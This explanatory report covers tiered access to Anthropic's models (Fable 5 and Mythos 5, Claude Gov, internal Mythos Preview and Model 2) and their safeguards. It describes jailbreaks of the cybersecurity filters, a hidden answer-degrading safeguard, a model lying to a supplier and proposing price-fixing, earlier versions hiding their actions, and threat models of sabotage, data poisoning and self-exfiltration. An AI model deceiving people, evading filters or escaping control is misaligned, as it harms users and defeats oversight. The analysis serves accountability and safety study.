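Under its rule for classifiers, Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significant change. That rule could not have caught the human feedback gap, because the fault lay in where the classifiers ran. Anthropic could have caught it with a simpler check, by testing every route daily with a prompt that the classifiers should block. A complete failure would show up almost at once. Anthropic was already running a similar check on its customers' routes, so adding the contractors' platforms would probably have taken little extra work, but no one had thought to list them.

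Gradual weakening is harder to detect. If an update lowers the share of harmful requests that a classifier blocks from 99% to 98%, twice as many get through. A tester would need about 2,300 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each version is compared only with the one before it, five updates that each lower the rate by one percentage point could pass unnoticed and leave the classifier blocking 94%. Comparing the latest version with the one originally evaluated would need only about 210 prompts per version for the same chance of detecting the decline.

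## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names, at the same price. The public got Claude Fable 5, with filters on several dangerous topics, and a small group of approved organisations got Claude Mythos 5, without some of those filters.

Anthropic had never released their predecessor, Mythos Preview, to the public. It used the model internally before announcing it in April, then gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, the company released Fable 5. The likely explanation is that it had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but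 went ahead with strong ones that also blocked a lot of harmless work.

### What happens to a request

Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). The cybersecurity filters work in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a language model used as a classifier, which combines the probe's result with its own to decide whether to block it.

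In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. The API returns a refusal with a stated reason unless the developer has opted in to having Opus 4.8 take over. TechSpot wrote that Fable 5 "silently routed" such questions to the older model, but this contradicts Anthropic's description of the notices.

In its launch post, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the other sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The average may hide large differences between users. If security staff and biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and always got Opus 4.8, while everyone else got it in 2% of their sessions, the average would still be only 4.9%. The assumption about biologists is plausible, because Anthropic set the filters to catch most questions about biology and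 chemistry.

### Who could use Mythos 5

Mythos 5 went first to the members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving cybersecurity defenders early access to its strongest models. The programme began in April with about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026). On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

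Anthropic required the new members to be organisations where a successful attack on their code was potentially catastrophic, and to meet its security requirements before they got the model. It estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic planned to add more Mythos 5 users in consultation with the US government.

The name Mythos 5 covers more than one variant. Glasswing members got the model without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic also planned a programme to give selected biologists the same model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters. A test of one group's version is weak evidence of how well the filters in the other group's version work.

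### Which version the tests covered

Anthropic published a single system card for both models and stated which one it used for each test. This is much clearer than Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick. However, some important results came from a third version.

| Test | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Main alignment audit, about 2,900 investigations | Mythos 5, without safeguards |
| Smaller audit of misuse, about 440 investigations | Fable 5, with classifiers and fallback |
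| Anthropic's tests of hacking ability | Mythos 5, without safeguards |
| AISI's tests of hacking ability | Early checkpoints of Mythos 5 |
| AISI's attacks on the cybersecurity filters | Fable 5's launch filters |
| Public bug bounty, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8, with similar filters |
| Private bug bounty, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 |
| Expert trials on biological weapons | An earlier, helpful-only snapshot |

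The alignment audit looked for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping them do harm. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.8 and inferred that Fable 5 "will be similar", since it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

That inference is sound as long as no filter intervenes and the two versions have the same instructions and tools. In one test of harmful requests, Mythos 5 gave harmless responses 97.1% of the time and Fable 5 96.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's chat website had a larger effect, raising Fable 5's figure to 98.5%. When Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending business, it lied to a supplier about a rival's prices, and in a competition it was the only model to propose price-fixing. No filter intervened, so these results also apply to Mythos 5.

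The inference is weaker when Opus 4.8 takes over. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that Fable 5's overall behaviour would be a mixture of the two models', and it had assessed both. But assessing each model separately does not test the handover, when Opus 4.8 continues a task that a more capable model has half finished. Handovers occurred in over half of the smaller audit's transcripts, and that audit found Fable 5 less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8. However, it covered only attempts at misuse, so it cannot show whether a handover makes the system more likely to deceive an honest user.

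A coding test called Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives some idea of how handovers affect performance. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts, more than four times the average rate for sessions. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 82.7% and Fable 5 84.3%. If handovers did no harm and the redirected tasks were no harder than the rest, Fable 5 should have scored about

$$0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7 \approx 86.9$$

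The 2.6-point shortfall could easily be due to chance, since Anthropic ran only a few hundred attempts. The redirected tasks may also have been harder. Even so, the two models' separate scores were not enough to predict the product's score.

The gap between the two versions in hacking depends on the task. Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts when given crashes in an old version of Firefox, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. In another test, which required reproducing known flaws, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. Approved customers therefore gained mainly in the ability to turn a flaw into an attack.

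Anthropic published no such scores for Fable 5, saying that the model's filters fire consistently and make it perform like Opus 4.8. In ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic also ran hacking tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests, and Fable 5 made no progress. Neither result measures what Opus 4.8 could do if it continued from the work the stronger model had done before the filters fired.

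The evidence for the filters is more mixed than the launch post suggests. The post cites a bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks, in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, the public part of the bounty, which accounted for about 1,000 hours, used Opus 4.8 with similar filters. The probe could not be identical, because it has to be trained on a particular model's internal activity. Hackers who attacked Fable 5 itself made 2,000 submissions and none worked, but they could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. AISI attacked the filters that Anthropic launched and within hours had a jailbreak for single questions about hacking. About two days later it had extended the jailbreak to some multi-step tasks, though the jailbreak did not work reliably on complete ones.

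### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one more safeguard, against people using it to develop frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the system card's original passage on this safeguard, which Anthropic has since replaced. According to the passage, the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". The system would make Fable 5's own answers less effective instead of handing the request to Opus 4.8. It could do this by changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) or fine-tuning a small number of weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

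Fortune (2026) summarised the critics' complaint that a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse. Researchers might also record a deliberately weakened answer as the best Fable 5 could do.

On 11 June, Anthropic apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. These are real engineering advantages, but the secrecy also left innocent users with no way to notice and report a mistake.

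The current system card confirms that Anthropic launched the hidden version of the safeguard, that this version modified the model's capabilities while the model was running, and that Anthropic then replaced it. Anthropic's documents confirm no other hidden safeguard on Fable 5. The hidden version probably ran in public for no more than three days, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 altogether on 12 June. Anthropic had disclosed it from the start, but on page 13 of a system card of more than 300 pages, and users who received a weakened answer could not tell that the policy had applied to them.

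The hidden safeguard also undermined inferences about Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because steering vectors or altered weights meant that the model answering a flagged request was not quite the one Anthropic had audited. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses this case to argue that training a model to behave well cannot guarantee how the deployed system behaves. It says developers should take guarantees about what happens when a model runs as seriously as their published specifications for its behaviour.

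### Export controls, 12 to 30 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government's letter cited national security but gave no specific concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

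The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing member. They had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this posed no special danger, because Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the report showed that the filters had a gap, but not that anyone had used it to reach Mythos 5's unusual abilities.

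On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The version with fewer filters therefore came back first, even though the complaint was about a way around the public version's filters. This makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the models, since Anthropic knew who its Glasswing members were but not the nationality of its ordinary users.

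Until then, Anthropic had chosen who got Mythos 5, in collaboration with the government. The order showed that the government could overrule Anthropic within hours and without explanation, on both the public and private models. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with transparent rules and technical evidence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

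Fable 5 returned with different filters. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The figure of under 5% of sessions and the attacks on the filters reported in the system card therefore relate to the June launch. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

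### Trusted access at Anthropic and OpenAI now

Anthropic has since moved from choosing members to taking applications. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), dated 6 October, describes three tiers of access for security teams, each including the latest Mythos model as well as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with fewer filters. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar programme for life scientists. Mythos 5.2 again shares its underlying model with a public version, Fable 5.2.

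OpenAI's Daybreak programme relies less on separate model names. Approved customers use the public GPT-6.2 Astra and switch on reduced refusals one request at a time. The normal refusals still apply to the rest of a customer's work, but someone who stole an approved account could also switch on reduced refusals.

In both companies' programmes, a model's name no longer identifies which version someone tested. "Opus 5.5" and "GPT-6.2 Astra" can each mean the public version or the one with fewer filters. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 therefore labels its results. For example, it gives Opus 5.5 a hacking score of 67.6% "without safeguards". The same row lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% and OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, but according to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so the row cannot be used to rank them.

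### Arguments over tiered access

The main argument for tiers is that they give defenders time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Glasswing's members had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, and Glasswing's 200 members are at most 0.1% of that number. The argument still holds because many members maintain software that others depend on, so one patch can protect millions of people who never had access.

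Tiers also make misuse harder. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could restart or rewind a conversation whenever a filter blocked it. The attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of short hacking tasks, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. However, each approved organisation gives attackers another way to reach the unfiltered model. Contractors had already used a flaw in Anthropic's feedback platforms to reach Mythos Preview.

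Anthropic requires customers to let it keep data from Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can catch attacks that get past its filters. According to its page for Mythos 5.2, the company makes a temporary exception for some vetted security customers who already had an agreement that it would store none of their data. But anyone who stole one of these customers' accounts would face both fewer filters and less monitoring.

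Critics object that tiers favour large incumbents. Axios observed that access to models was now a source of competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent and data, and that AI companies were helping to decide who gets it. Few start-ups write software whose failure could affect 100 million people. Anthropic can reply that a flaw in Apple's or Microsoft's code endangers more people than a flaw in a start-up's. This argument is convincing for companies securing their own products, but less so for companies that sell security, because approval gives them a better tool than their unapproved rivals have.

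Anthropic has reduced this advantage over time. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, and the October programme let security teams apply for Mythos directly. The first members still had a head start of about six months over those teams.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the stronger version. Independent researchers can test Fable 5 on most subjects, but Opus 4.8 usually answers questions about hacking or biology, so Anthropic's most alarming results are the hardest to reproduce. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports critics' fears that the restrictions on AI development, and their secrecy, would obstruct academic research.

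AISI tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 and found that the model could take over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview. This is useful independent support, although Anthropic decided who could test the model and AISI did not have the final version for that work. In June, Anthropic said safety testers would be a priority for future Glasswing places. If someone other than Anthropic chose these testers and they could test the final version, they could check the company's claims about Mythos 5 without a public release of the unfiltered model.

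## Claude Gov: models trained for government customers

Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for US national security agencies, differs from public models in its training as well as its filters, whereas Claude Mythos 5 shares its weights with a public model and differs in its filters. When Anthropic announced the Claude Gov models in June 2025, it said it had built them based on feedback from government customers and would limit them to people working in classified environments. They were meant to be better at reading intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and certain foreign languages, and to "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* adds that they could run in top secret settings, citing a person familiar with the product.

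Agencies were already using the models by then. Court records date the Defense Department's use to March 2025, so Claude Gov apparently went undisclosed for about three months. Claude Gov is easy to confuse with Claude for Government, an app for federal, state and local offices that usually gets new Claude models shortly after their commercial release.

### What a lawsuit revealed about the safeguards

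Much of the public detail about Claude Gov comes from Anthropic's March 2026 lawsuit against the department. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a custom fine-tuned version of Claude that is also less prone to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis. The announcement mentioned fewer refusals only for classified information.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Claude Gov's safeguards with those of the commercial product. Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. Unlike the commercial classifiers, the monitor cannot block anything.

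The usage policy customers agree to follow is also looser. By January 2026 the version for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight. Anthropic could not enforce those bans by technical means or directly see what the department did with the model.

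### What is known about the testing

The 2025 announcement claimed that the models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". It named no tests and gave no results.

The same tests can produce different results, especially for a model trained to refuse less. Suppose a test contains 500 harmful requests, and the commercial model refuses 490 while the government model refuses 430. If the 60 extra answers all concern foreign intelligence, the training did what the customer wanted. If 15 of them help someone track a journalist, the training had effects beyond its purpose. Anthropic's sentence would be true in both cases. A reader would need the results for each type of request to tell which had happened.

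The department and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it for use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. This account comes from a court declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government did not rebut the declaration and relied on its description of the testing. The order includes no test results or information on whether the testers checked how the model responds to unlawful requests.

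In one respect, the evidence should stay valid longer than it does for a commercial product, because Anthropic cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery, and the weights stay the same until the department installs a replacement. Nobody can therefore do what OpenAI did with GPT-4o, when it released new weights under the same name. The department and its contractors could still change the instructions and tools around the model.

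### The constitution's scope

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how the model should behave and why, and that the company uses in training. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that it "is written for our mainline, general-access Claude models" and that Anthropic has "some models built for specialized uses that don't fully fit this constitution". The company promises to keep evaluating how best to make such models meet the constitution's core objectives.

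The passage does not name Claude Gov, but a model restricted to classified settings is clearly not a general-access one. The passage also does not specify which parts of the constitution a specialised model might not fit, or whether another document replaces them. Anthropic might train Claude Gov on nearly the whole constitution and relax a few rules about secret documents, or it might have changed much more. The difference matters most for illegal orders, which a soldier can refuse but a model trained to refuse less might follow.

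### The dispute with the Defense Department

The two bans in the usage policy caused little trouble until the autumn of 2025. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was then in talks to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

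On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive defence systems. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

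Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he said that Anthropic had been the first company to provide custom models for national security customers. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the label. Hegseth wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". Anthropic replied in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported all lawful national security uses except those two.

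The department's formal case was about trust in the model. In a memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government first suggested that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. It later dropped that claim and argued that the company might poison a future version before delivering it. A military customer could reasonably worry about this, since ordinary tests could miss deliberately hidden behaviour. But the same worry applies to any supplier of AI models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black box.

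Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different supply chain laws. The results conflict:

- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the District Court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, and that the label did not meet the legal definition, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.
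- On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the separate label by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

The judges in the majority had signalled their view in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that "the model is still unpredictable". In his opinion for the court, Katsas left it to the defense secretary to weigh the risks of a new technology.

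On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

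According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, the surviving label currently covers Claude only as a direct part of Defense Department contracts and subcontracts. Other agencies can still buy Claude, and the page still advertises Claude Gov models for classified work on Amazon's cloud. The government has not acted as if it feared sabotage. The District Court cites April news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos.

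### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes some of the clauses. The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes" but may not let them independently control autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

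That condition makes the clause weaker than Anthropic's ban, because a policy change could remove the requirement. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. But the only policy with a fixed date in the published clauses is a January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

An amendment of 2 March rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

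| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service |
|---|---|---|
| Main limits on use | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions |
| Model | Fine-tuned to refuse less | No "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models |
| Filters | Record risk scores but cannot block | OpenAI runs and updates them |
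| What the supplier can see | No direct view of use | Cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop" |
| Basis for this account | A court declaration that the government did not rebut | OpenAI's own announcement |

OpenAI criticises other companies for removing guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies, and the court's description of Claude Gov fits that criticism. A ban that the supplier cannot monitor or enforce depends on the customer's good faith. OpenAI's filters could stop some misuse, but a filter checking a request to summarise a list of phone locations may not be able to determine whose phones they are or whether a judge has approved the search. In a leaked memo to staff, quoted in the District Court's order, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the business, and neither company has published tests that would show whether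 he was right.

Less is publicly known about Google and xAI. In 2025 the department gave each of them an agreement worth up to $200 million, like those it gave Anthropic and OpenAI. These figures are spending limits and contain no information about filters or refusals in classified use. Hegseth's January order would put the "any lawful use" provision into any new contract with either company.

### Why the rules differ, and how much needs to be secret

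Ordinary safeguards have interfered with legitimate government work. In 2025 a commercial Claude model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix this. Intelligence analysts would presumably have the same problem.

The department also objects to a private company deciding which lawful operations its software will support. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes this argument against the August ruling. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier keeps that control. This is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does not explain why the public should not know what the chosen model will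 refuse.

Some secrecy is necessary. Test prompts drawn from real intelligence work could show an adversary what an agency is looking for, and a list of the model's weak points would help anyone trying to deceive it. The general rules are less sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published some of theirs, and disclosing that Claude Gov is allowed to analyse foreign intelligence exposes no particular operation. Anthropic could probably list the kinds of request on which Claude Gov's training differs from the commercial model's and keep the examples classified. Without such a list, Americans cannot read the rules for a model their government might use on them, although they can read the rules for the commercial version.

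### Who could check in the public's place

The Defense Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has staff with security clearances and can audit how officials use a model. The risk scores that Claude Gov records would be a good starting point, since Anthropic cannot see them. However, the law lets the defense secretary block an audit that involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans, as long as Congress is told why. An audit of the department would also reveal little about how Anthropic trained the model.

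Congress can hear classified evidence in closed session, but it depends on what the department sends. One of the supply chain laws required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered before labelling Anthropic. The District Court found that he sent six identical notices that did not discuss such measures, and Congress did not ask for more.

The court revealed more about Claude Gov than Anthropic's announcement had, but only because the government had punished a supplier that was able to sue. A company content with its contract has no reason to put its safeguards on the record, and people whom an agency wrongly monitors may never find out.

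Cleared evaluators could examine the model directly. Classification does not rule this out, since Anthropic and the Department of Energy worked together to evaluate a model in a top secret environment in 2024. But it is difficult to find cleared evaluators who are independent. The department's testers work for the customer, as OpenAI's cleared researchers do for the supplier, and testers elsewhere in the government, such as those at CAISI, still answer to the president. After Trump's order in February, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency told Anthropic to stop work.

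An outside group with clearances, reporting to Congress as well as to the department, would be better placed to run the commercial model's safety tests on Claude Gov. It could publish the refusal rate for each kind of request without releasing any prompts. It would need to repeat the tests whenever the department installed a new model.

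## Mythos Preview and Model 2: models used inside the company

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Some of the companies in Project Glasswing got it later, several weeks before the project became public. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after its staff began using it. Until then, the company's latest risk report covered nothing stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model than the one its engineers were using.

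### Six weeks of internal use

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released with the announcement, describes heavy use of Mythos Preview for writing code, generating data and carrying out long tasks by itself as an agent. Teams in research, model training, security and safeguards all had access to it, and people sometimes checked its work only infrequently. The model could not manage access controls, which determine who can open which systems. It still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the update considers, and Anthropic wrote that it could not rely on limited permissions to rule out any of them.

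Those actions mostly concern Anthropic's own work. A misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) might deliberately do poor safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of later models. It might also copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. An ordinary customer's copy of Claude has little chance to do most of this, because it has no access to Anthropic's training data or code. The update leaves out risks from outside use because so few outsiders had the model.

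Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Part of its argument was that earlier models had been used heavily without any sign of hidden goals. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in ability than earlier releases. Anthropic had also seen the model take actions it shouldn't have to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions of it had occasionally hidden what they had done.

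In the update, Anthropic also admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but said the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

### Did Anthropic's own policy require earlier disclosure?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its own set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Section 3.1 of version 3.0, which applied at the time, required the company to publish a discussion of how a new model changed the latest risk report in two situations:

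- when it "publicly deploy[s]" a model significantly more capable than those in the report
- within 30 days of "determining" that an internal model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

The policy's 30-day rule covers any internal model doing "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April. A critic's post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that this was probably too late under the public-deployment rule and may also have been too late under the 30-day rule.

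The policy never defines "publicly deploy". If the term covers any use outside Anthropic, the company owed the discussion as soon as the first partners got the model, but if it means an announced launch, the discussion on 7 April was on time. Anthropic can't easily argue that only general availability counts, because it applied the rule to the April release in its system card, even though the general public still had no access. The critic sees no principled reason why a release to 40 or so extra organisations should count as public when an earlier one to the launch partners did not. The launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where a misaligned model could do enormous damage.

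In ordinary English, quiet access for a few companies is not public, which favours Anthropic. The broad reading is also awkward because lending a model to a government tester would count as deploying it, and the developer would have to publish its discussion before the tests had finished. But the launch partners were using Mythos Preview for their own security work, and the rule seems meant to keep the published risk assessment up to date with the models in use. The broad reading serves that purpose better.

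The 30-day rule depends on what "significant" means. The critic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to interpret it, and its answer was that "above and beyond" already compares the new model with the public ones, so a clear increase in risk should be enough. The critic was less sure, because "significant" could mean that the increase must be large in absolute terms. Suppose a new model raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The risk has doubled, but the increase is only 1 in 100,000, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is significant.

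It also depends on when Anthropic made its determination, because the 30 days start then and the policy sets no deadline for making one.

| Reading of the policy | When the discussion was due | Was 7 April on time? |
|---|---|---|
| "Publicly deploy" means any use outside Anthropic | When the first partners got the model | No, several weeks late |
| "Publicly deploy" means the announced launch | 7 April | Yes |
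| Anthropic determined on 24 February that the model posed significant extra risk | Late March | No, nearly two weeks late |
| Anthropic determined this after about 8 March | After 7 April | Yes |
| The extra risk was not significant | No deadline under the 30-day rule | Yes |

According to Claude's analysis, which the post reproduces, Anthropic conceded that it was not aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. That makes an early determination unlikely, so Anthropic may well have followed the rule's wording. But under such a rule, a company that is slow to assess its models gets more time. The critic suggests making the determination before internal use begins, and defining public deployment as any deployment outside Anthropic.

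The critic doubts that the breach, if it was one, changed the danger much, and is more worried that Anthropic may be unable to follow its own checklist. Others object that the company has given itself too much discretion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility.

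### Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed two more internal models under placeholder names. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely even inside the company. Model 2 was more capable than Mythos 5, and staff were already using it heavily. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) lists its uses as writing software, generating training data and automating other engineering tasks.

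The report covers the period up to 15 July, so Model 2 was apparently in use as an undisclosed variant for at least a month before the public learned of it. Since August it has been a private variant, publicly known but usable only by Anthropic. Nothing published suggests that the company reserved it for executives.

Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many tasks relevant to internal use", but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The report gives scores on two measures:

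| Model | Who could use it in August | CoBench | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic and selected organisations | 54.8% | |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic and selected organisations | 50.3% | 161.29 |
| Model 2 | Anthropic only | 62.8% | 162.79 |

CoBench consists of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and development, according to Lü Qian's *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前"自曝"新模型与安全事故* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Model 2's score is equivalent to solving 282 of them, compared with 226 for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a system that could completely replace its technical staff would score at least 85%, or about 382 problems.

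If each model tried each problem once, the standard error is about 2.3 points for each score and about 3.3 points for the difference between two scores. Model 2 scored 12.5 points above Mythos 5, a gap of nearly four standard errors, which is too large to be luck. Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points below the older Mythos Preview, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Model 2 led Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Mowshowitz puts that lead at about a month of progress, and Lü notes that the margin of error was wide. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not bother to give an internal tool a full set of general skills. If so, a rival or regulator looking only at general benchmarks would underestimate how useful the model was to Anthropic. Someone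 looking only at its scores on Anthropic's own problems could overestimate how useful it would be to others, because those scores may not carry over to their problems.

Outsiders cannot settle this by running the tests themselves, because they have access to neither Model 2 nor CoBench's problems. Anthropic itself wrote that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", which left it less confident than before about how much AI was speeding up its research.

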